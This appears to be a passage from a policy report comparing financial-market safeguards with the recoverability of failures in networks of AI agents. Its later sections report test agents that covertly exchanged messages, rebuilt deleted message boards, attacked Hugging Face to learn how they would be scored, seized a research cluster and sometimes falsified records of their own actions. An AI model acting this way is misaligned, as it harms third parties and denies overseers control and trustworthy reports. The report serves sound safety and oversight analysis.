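*“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility*, by SEC researchers Hughes, Ritter and Zhang, examined large price moves that quickly reversed. It found fewer under the bands than before 2010, when single shares had no market-wide limits or pauses. Comparing the bands with the simpler pauses of 2010 to 2013 gave different results depending on the method. Even the clearer pre-2010 comparison can't show that the bands caused the drop, because other rules changed over the same years and some periods are calmer than others.

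Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, used the rule's gradual introduction to avoid part of this problem. The bands covered only large companies and some heavily traded funds from April 2013, and began to cover everything else in August. If the bands reduced mistaken trades, cancellations should have fallen first in the large companies.

Cancellations fell in the first phase, but they also fell in the smaller companies, which had no bands yet, so something else was probably responsible. In the second phase, cancellations were more common than under the 2010 pauses, and Moise and Flaherty found no reduction overall. Their data did not show why each trade was cancelled, so some cancellations may have had nothing to do with mistaken prices. Trading pauses became rarer in large companies but more common in small ones.

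The exchanges' assessment was more favourable. According to the SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019), which made the bands permanent, the exchanges counted days on which a single share had at least six cancelled trades, and found fewer of them under the bands. Both results can be true because Moise and Flaherty count every cancelled trade. If exchanges cancel 600 trades in one share in one day, Moise and Flaherty count 600 cancellations and the exchanges count one event, so cancellations could rise while the exchanges' count fell.

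The bands do seem to catch many temporary gaps in trading. In studies cited by the SEC, more than 90 percent of the episodes in which a price reached its limit ended within five seconds, too soon to cause a pause. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) reports that about 97,000 episodes led to 10,763 pauses in 2025, up from 8,787 pauses in 2024. Prices would have come back without a limit in some of the other 86,000 or so episodes, so we can't credit the bands with all of them.

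Moise (2023), in *Circuit Breakers, Illiquidity, and the COVID-19 Crisis*, studied trading pauses from January to April 2020. Prices reversed after 76 percent of the pauses in large companies and major funds, and after 79 percent in other securities. This suggests that most pauses came from a temporary shortage of buyers or sellers rather than news, although the designers of the pauses had meant them mainly for real changes in value.

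Moise also compared securities that paused with securities that reached or crossed a limit without pausing. Trading was more expensive in those that paused, especially the smaller ones. The pauses may have caused this, but those securities may already have been in worse trouble. Another complication is that on February 24, 2020, just as the pandemic was unsettling markets, the exchanges narrowed the bands for the start of the trading day. They had estimated that this change alone could quadruple the number of shares reaching their limits at that time of day.

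These studies are decent evidence that the bands deal with small disruptions, but they can't show what the bands would do in a much larger crash, because the sample doesn't contain one.

### Repairing the safeguard

August 24, 2015, brought a new kind of disruption, because trading pauses and late openings in some securities made others hard to price. Regulators and exchanges responded by changing the pauses, which were themselves a safeguard. Since November 2017, a paused share can't trade anywhere until its home exchange has held an auction to reopen it, and the exchanges have made their auction procedures more similar. The SEC acknowledged in 2019 that no day like August 24 had yet tested these changes.

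An earlier repair, a safeguard that kept trades within price bands, worked badly for years. If a share did not trade in its opening auction, the system based the bands on the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell. Suppose a small company's shares closed at $30, and the only offers the next morning are to buy at $20 and to sell at $60. The midpoint is $40, so a 10 percent band allows trades only between $36 and $44. A reasonable sale at $30 is outside the band, and trading may pause for no good reason.

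In April 2016 the SEC approved using the previous day's closing price instead (SEC, 2016). Pauses then fell by more than 75 percent, according to Hughes in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan*. If the change explains the whole fall, at least three out of four pauses had been unnecessary. The rule did improve, but this took about three years of daily operation and thousands of harmless errors. A safeguard that operates only in rare disasters would not provide that much experience to learn from.

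The price bands can still fail. On June 3, 2024, a software update apparently produced incorrect bands, which halted trading in dozens of stocks. Berkshire Hathaway's most expensive shares briefly appeared to have lost 99 percent of their value, and the New York Stock Exchange cancelled the mistaken trades.

### After CrowdStrike, mostly voluntary changes

Regulators imposed most of the market rules, but the response to the CrowdStrike outage was largely voluntary. Within a week, CrowdStrike promised to release detection rules in stages and give customers more control over when they received them. It also added the missing bounds check to its sensor. By comparison, the price bands took three years to introduce.

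In June 2025 Microsoft announced an early version of Windows features that would let security products run outside the kernel, so that a crash in one should do much less damage. It also developed a way to send repairs remotely to computers that can't start, which would address the main cause of the long delays in 2024. And it required security companies in its partner program to release updates gradually.

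That last requirement is closer to a regulation than a voluntary promise, because Microsoft controls which programs can run in the Windows kernel. But Microsoft isn't a neutral regulator, since it sells security software that competes with its partners' products.

When one company voluntarily changes its practices after a failure, others often don't follow. Symantec began releasing its updates in stages after its 2007 failure, but CrowdStrike was still not doing this with its detection rules 17 years later. The price bands, by contrast, were mandatory for exchanges.

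The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers part of the gap. It requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to test their systems, report serious incidents and manage their dependence on technology suppliers. It also lets regulators supervise the most important suppliers directly. The first list of these suppliers, published in November 2025, includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not CrowdStrike. The EU proposed DORA in 2020, so it was not a response to the outage.

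The UK government introduced its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025. The bill extends existing cybersecurity rules to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' computers, and allows regulators to designate critical suppliers. Neither DORA nor the bill sets a general requirement for security companies to release their updates in stages.

### Longer trading hours and a cheaper audit trail

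US exchanges plan to begin trading shares almost around the clock, five days a week, on December 6, 2026. Fewer people trade at night, so a large sell order is more likely to run out of buyers. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets temporary price limits from 9:00 pm to 4:00 am Eastern time. To their credit, regulators approved this safeguard before overnight trading begins. But in the LULD Plan's *LULD Overnight Submission Letter*, the exchanges said that overnight trading could begin without it.

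The overnight limits are much looser than the daytime ones. The lower limit is generally 20 percent below the closing price or the price at 7:45 pm, whichever is lower, and the upper limit is 20 percent above the higher of the two. If a share closes at $50 and rises to $54 by 7:45, it can trade anywhere from $40 to $64.80 that night. An investor could sell for 26 percent less than the 7:45 price. Trading does not pause automatically at the limit, although the share's home exchange can halt it until the overnight session ends.

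The exchanges chose a 20 percent price limit because overnight trading venues already use it. They intend to study the first months of trading and then propose permanent limits. One of those venues, Blue Ocean, failed in August 2024 when orders overloaded its system, and Korean investors lost their trades. Price limits would not have prevented the overload.

Regulators are also trying to spend less on the audit trail, their main tool for finding out what happened in a crash. Its annual costs had been projected to exceed $248 million, and cuts lowered the 2025 forecast to about $196 million, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback*. In July 2025 a federal appeals court rejected how the SEC had divided those costs but left the database intact (Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit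 Trail* (2025)). The SEC later approved a two-year interim funding model. It is also considering running the database directly, though probably not before late 2027, as Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of Consolidated Audit Trail* reports.

A cheaper database can still be a good one, depending on what the exchanges leave out. They proposed, among other things, to stop collecting the offers that market makers post for options. That could make a crash harder to investigate, because investigators need to know when offers disappeared as well as which trades went through, as the uncertainty over Sarao's fake orders showed.

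### What learning from failure requires

Writing rules after a failure can help only if enough of the system, its regulators and its customers survive to write the rules and benefit from them. The 2010 crash easily met this condition. But a rule written after the first failure can't protect anyone from that failure, even if it is catastrophic.

Investigators also need to identify the cause, at least roughly. Price bands can work with less knowledge of the cause than most rules, because they limit prices whether the selling came from a fund, a spoofer or a software fault. Regulators could therefore act in 2010 while researchers were still arguing. CrowdStrike's engineers, by contrast, had to find the missing 21st value before they could correct the code that looked for it.

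Someone must then have the authority to make everyone follow the rule. In 2010 the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in falling shares while other exchanges kept trading them as usual. The SEC had the authority to approve one set of price bands for all the exchanges, and when trading in a share pauses now, it pauses on every exchange.

For rules to keep the next failure small, the system must also change more slowly than they do. Exchanges introduced the first pauses in single shares 35 days after the 2010 crash. The price bands took almost three years and did not cover every share for the full trading day until May 2014, and Knight failed in the meantime.

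Suppose serious failures happen at random, on average once every five years, and a good rule takes three years to produce. The chance of another failure during those three years is 1 − e^(−3/5), or about 45 percent. If growth or new technology makes failures five times as frequent, the chance rises to 95 percent. If engineers replace the system every year, the rule will apply to a system three versions newer than the one that failed.

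A quick temporary rule can fill some of the gap, as the June 2010 pauses did. But according to Moise, those pauses halted trading in large companies' shares too often, sometimes because of a single mistaken trade, and the auctions that restarted trading worked poorly.

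## Do networks of AI agents have what made these failures recoverable?

Regulators could introduce trading pauses 35 days after the 2010 crash because exchanges with the power to halt trading already existed. Nobody has that power over an open ecosystem where AI agents with many different owners interact over the internet. Other agents run on one company's platform, which is more like an exchange.

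### What exchanges have that the internet lacks

The table compares the features that made market failures easier to stop, undo or pay for.

| | Stock exchange | One company's agent platform | Open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who can halt everything | Yes | Yes, for the company's own agents | No |
| Known participants | Brokers register and answer for customers' orders | The company has accounts and logs | Often unknown |
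| Few possible actions | Mainly buying, selling and cancelling | Only if the company restricts its agents | Almost anything software can do |
| Delay before actions are final | About a day for US shares | Sometimes, within the company's own systems | Depends on the service |
| Power to cancel | Officials, under published rules | The company, for its own records | Each affected party separately |
| An outside value that attracts correction | Usually | Rarely | Rarely |
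| Money to cover losses | Capital rules and clearing houses | The company's own funds | No general requirement |

A company that runs a platform can stop its own agents, usually knows whose account each one belongs to, and can restore its own records from a backup. It has much less control once an agent acts elsewhere, for example by changing another company's website. On the open internet, these protections exist only where individual services provide them, as when a bank reverses a payment.

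Suppose a shop's agent misreads a stock list and orders 10,000 heaters instead of 100. The manufacturer's agent accepts and orders 10,000 motors, and the motor factory's agent buys copper. If all three agents use the same marketplace, its operator can freeze the orders and cancel them together. If they deal by email, the shop has to ask the manufacturer to cancel, and the manufacturer may refuse because it would have 9,900 unwanted motors. Outsiders also can't profit from noticing the shop's mistake, whereas traders can profit from buying shares that have fallen too far, which pushes the price back up.

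Agents that trade shares keep most of the exchange's protections because their orders go through a broker, but agents that write software or buy supplies keep fewer. In 2025 Hammond and colleagues described networks of advanced agents as rare and mostly confined to tightly controlled settings such as automated warehouses. People therefore had little experience of how these networks fail, though they have gained more since.

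### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented failure among AI agents so far happened on one company's platform, where the operator could stop everything. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack software. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents contacted each other and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, mainly to look for clues about how OpenAI would score the test.

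This was much closer to an emergent failure than Knight's was. Wijk and colleagues found that groups of agents reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone. But one unreleased model drove most of the attack, so the failure was also partly a single fault repeated across many copies of that model.

The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

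| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent left the first known message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet |
| July 5 | Security staff began responding to an outage the agents had caused; their repairs happened to erase the messages |
| July 8 | Agents in new tests set up another message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
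| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| July 19 | OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity |
| July 20 | OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face |

OpenAI therefore took nine days to learn that its own agents were attacking another company, and by then nearly ten weeks had passed since the first message. It could have stopped the agents at any time, but the people responding to the July outage did not know how significant the messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company missed several earlier signs. Knight's staff also overlooked warning emails, but they knew something was wrong within minutes of the market opening.

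The early repair didn't last, either. OpenAI's staff erased the agents' message board and restarted the tests, but the new agents soon built another one, whereas CrowdStrike's faulty file stayed deleted.

The Record reported that Hugging Face had to defend itself without knowing whose agents were attacking. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that Hugging Face's staff and AI agents had detected and stopped the activity on Hugging Face's systems before the two companies made contact. But Hugging Face could not switch off the attacking agents. From July 13 to 19, those agents turned to OpenAI's own network, where they gained full control of a research cluster.

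Hugging Face may not have been solely responsible for ending the attack. Activity wound down after many of the agents' test runs ended on July 12, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many ended then.

The known harm was limited. The only customer content accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the test, according to Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks on repairs, according to a lawsuit by California's attorney general described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model and restricted researchers' access to it.

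This incident supports the view that failures among AI agents stay bounded. Hundreds of agents with unusual hacking skills attacked a major platform for days, and the platform survived with little known damage to its customers. OpenAI had deliberately reduced safeguards for the test, and it concluded in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues did not check the claims in that report.

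But a single operator could end this failure by stopping tests on its own computers. If 700 different owners had run the agents, Hugging Face or the police would have had to find and persuade each of them. The agents were also pursuing a narrow goal. With the same access, they could have done much more harm if they had been trying to destroy data.

### How long other incidents went unnoticed

Several other incidents took months to come to light. Anthropic, another AI developer, used AI to search 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases in which its models had got into real computer systems. The search missed a fourth case from January 2026. Anthropic found that case only in August while preparing records for METR, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*.

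ITPro also cites a Reuters report, based on the work of six independent investigators, that OpenAI's agents had left each other messages on ten more websites, which was closer to spam than to hacking. In October OpenAI disclosed four further incidents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the company rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

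OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by late September, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, and people had to clean up public wiki pages that agents had used as message boards. An agent also reportedly got into an Australian government website. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had been slower than it wanted to be because it was working through petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of activity logs, according to Business Today's *AI safety alarms grow*.

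In a lawsuit filed on November 16, California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times and had disclosed only 27 of those cases. It also alleges that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and that OpenAI took the activity for part of the test and kept going. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety and says it has added new ways to stop dangerous tasks and a round-the-clock response system, according to Inc. Russia.

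IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports a rough measure of the delay across the industry. Manifold Security, which sells security for AI systems, collected 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from an agent's first harmful action to the company's disclosure was 70 days. Companies may detect an incident long before they disclose it, so the median detection time is probably shorter. The sample also omits incidents that nobody has discovered.

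Even so, these delays are very different from those in markets. The exchange's software reacted within seconds in 2010, and Citigroup's trader found the mistaken order after about 15 minutes. Market failures are easier to notice because trades change a public price, so everyone can see that something is happening even if nobody knows why. An agent that copies a file or edits an obscure web page may not leave any of the signs that people watch for.

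Most of these incidents seem to have done little damage, which helps explain why they went unnoticed for so long. People would probably notice a severe failure sooner, but they would still have to search the same enormous logs to investigate it, and some of the damage could already be permanent.

### Can agents find and repair failures faster than people?

AI agents can also help defenders, as they did at Hugging Face, where the company's own AI models helped detect the intrusion and helped staff reconstruct what had happened. Such help could save a lot of time for a security team that has to read thousands of log entries. Software could also have read the burst of alerts that overwhelmed Citigroup's employee.

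Agents may also remove weaknesses before anyone exploits them. The Indian Express article *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* describes a system that OpenAI tested on the Linux operating system in October 2026. Within 30 hours it had reproduced 1,724 flaws, and it confirmed that an intruder could use 948 of them to take full control of a computer. The test cost about $1.2 million. The system also writes patches, which security researchers review before reporting the flaws to Linux's maintainers.

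Human review can become the slowest step. If a researcher needed two hours to check each of the 948 patches, the review would take 1,896 hours, or about 47 working weeks for one person, after a machine search that took little more than a day. Users then have to install the patches, and many of WannaCry's victims had not installed theirs in time. The number of flaws that companies and researchers disclose each month had already more than doubled, from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Google figures in the same article.

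Detection is also less reliable than its speed suggests. An AI search missed the Anthropic incident. Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of their analysis to AI agents because there was so much material, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. Fast detection would help most if an agent's alert could trigger a simple, safe response, such as disconnecting a test system, before people work out the cause.

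### Trading agents in a simulated crash

According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told a conference in November 2026 that failures like OpenAI's could easily happen in financial markets. Most of an exchange's protections would apply to AI agents there, so markets are a favourable test of whether those protections work for agents.

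Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, ran such a test in a simulation. They first measured how three AI models would trade. Each model saw 108 market situations three times, and in each it held 300 shares and had to buy, sell or do nothing. Some situations included a false headline that the company was under investigation. OpenAI's Luna sold in 77 percent of those cases, and DeepSeek and Gemini sold in all of them. When the models sold, they almost always sold all their shares.

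The models behaved differently when prices fell without a headline. Luna never traded. DeepSeek usually sold after a large fall if it was already losing money on the shares, while Gemini sometimes sold and sometimes bought.

Wang and Saxena then put simulated agents with these habits into a market for one stock worth $100. Ordinary investors buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100. To imitate the 2010 crash, a large seller sells 220,000 shares over five minutes, or 733 a second. The price falls until investors are buying about as fast as the seller is selling, which happens roughly $9.17 below $100 (733 ÷ 80). Without any AI agents, the simulated price fell 9.2 percent.

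The table shows the average largest fall with 400 agents, each of which starts with 300 shares and makes a decision every four minutes.

| What starts the fall | No agents | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False headline | 0.1% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| Seller of 120,000 shares over ten minutes | 2.6% | 2.6% | 6.7% | 4.6% |
| Seller of 220,000 shares over five minutes | 9.2% | 9.2% | 17.3% | 10.8% |

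The 17.3 percent figure, nearly double the original crash, comes from the worst of the three models. The falling price put the DeepSeek agents at a loss, so they sold, which pushed the price down further. They sold about two thirds of their owners' shares at least 5 percent below the true value. The price later recovered, but those owners still bore the loss.

A pause modelled on the US price bands reduced the DeepSeek fall only from 17.3 to 12.9 percent. After the false headline, with 200 or 400 agents, the pause never started in 300 runs. The agents' orders arrived over about four minutes, slowly enough for the bands to move down with the price.

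Controls inside the trading system worked much better. One froze new orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall, and another stopped any agent that had lost more than 3 percent. Neither depended on a decision by the AI model. Together they brought the fall back to 9.2 percent. But when Wang and Saxena replaced the 3 percent limit with an automatic sale, the price fell by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks, because each sale pushed other agents past their own limits.

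Making the agents faster also made the crash worse. With decisions every minute, the DeepSeek fall reached 35.9 percent.

There are good reasons not to treat these figures as forecasts. The simulation has one thinly traded stock, which all the agents hold. Real agents would not all follow the same four-minute schedule, and when Wang and Saxena varied the timing from one to ten minutes, the false headline crashed the market in 13 percent of runs instead of all of them. With 600 agents, though, it crashed the market in 97 percent. The simulated agents are also simplified versions of academic designs, and real brokers must check orders from their customers' agents.

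The simulation also can't test whether prices would recover. The stock's true value stays fixed except in a separate test, and the ordinary investors always buy more when the price drops, unlike many trading firms in 2010. Most other networks of AI agents lack this outside value and these willing buyers, so the simulation can't show whether a network would recover without them.

The number of agents in the simulation is plausible. Wang and Saxena cite more than 150,000 accounts with AI trading agents at one US broker, Robinhood, by September 2026. In a simulated market five times as deep, 1,500 agents were enough to cause a crash after the false headline.

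### Could anyone supply the missing features?

Researchers have proposed identifiers for AI agents that would let a website find out who is responsible for an agent that contacts it. With these, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI on the first day. Companies could build the identifiers on existing login systems. However, agents that are already breaking rules may hide their identifiers, and so may criminals. Websites could turn away agents without identifiers, but they would first have to tell agents apart from people.

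An identifier also doesn't give anyone the power to stop the agent. According to Wang and Saxena, no one has solved the problem of withdrawing an agent's permissions from every service it uses before a failure spreads. An exchange can disconnect a broker at one point, but an agent might have separate permissions at a bank, a cloud company and twenty suppliers.

Registration would go further by requiring each operator to have a contact who can stop its agents, and perhaps to carry insurance for the damage they cause. Brokers already have to register and hold capital. A similar rule could work for large AI companies, which regulators can find and fine, but it would hardly work for someone running a downloaded model at home. In its lawsuit, California pursues part of the same aim without registration by arguing that outside companies should not have to pay to contain attacks by OpenAI's agents.

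Rollback means returning a system to an earlier state. Wang and Saxena suggest recording who wrote each entry in an agent's memory, so that people can find and undo decisions based on a false one. This could work well for a company's own database, but it can't unsend an email or make a supplier take back 9,900 motors. The agents also have to be unable to alter the records. In about 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents successfully falsified parts of the record of their own actions, though only on a small scale.

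Pauses between systems, which Hammond and colleagues suggest, need something to measure. An exchange can use the price. For agents that exchange messages, an operator could instead limit how many others each message reaches. Wang and Saxena show why this matters with a formula from the study of epidemics:

R = k × p

Here k is the number of agents that read each message, p is the chance that a reader follows a harmful instruction and passes it on, and R is the average number of new agents each affected agent spreads the problem to. The problem dies out if R is below 1 and can keep growing if R is above 1. The table uses a p of 10.7 percent, based on the most resistant model in a test they cite.

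| Agents that read each message | R | Chance that one affected agent starts a lasting outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.54 | 0% |
| 10 | 1.07 | 14% |
| 20 | 2.14 | 85% |

The real chances may be lower, because the test measured how often a model followed a harmful instruction, not how often it also passed the instruction on. The formula also assumes that each agent's response is independent. But it shows that a platform can contain an outbreak by limiting how widely agents can broadcast, even if some of them still spread harmful instructions. A platform's operator can set that limit for every user. On the open internet, many separate services would have to adopt a limit, and agents could move to a service that hadn't.

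Limits on messages don't help when agents influence each other through something they all read, such as a price or a public database. If a database wrongly lists a medicine as out of stock, a thousand agents may order more of it, each responding sensibly to the false entry. Blocking faulty agents won't stop the orders, because none of these agents is faulty. Someone has to correct the entry or pause the orders, and on the open internet there may be nobody who can do that for every agent.
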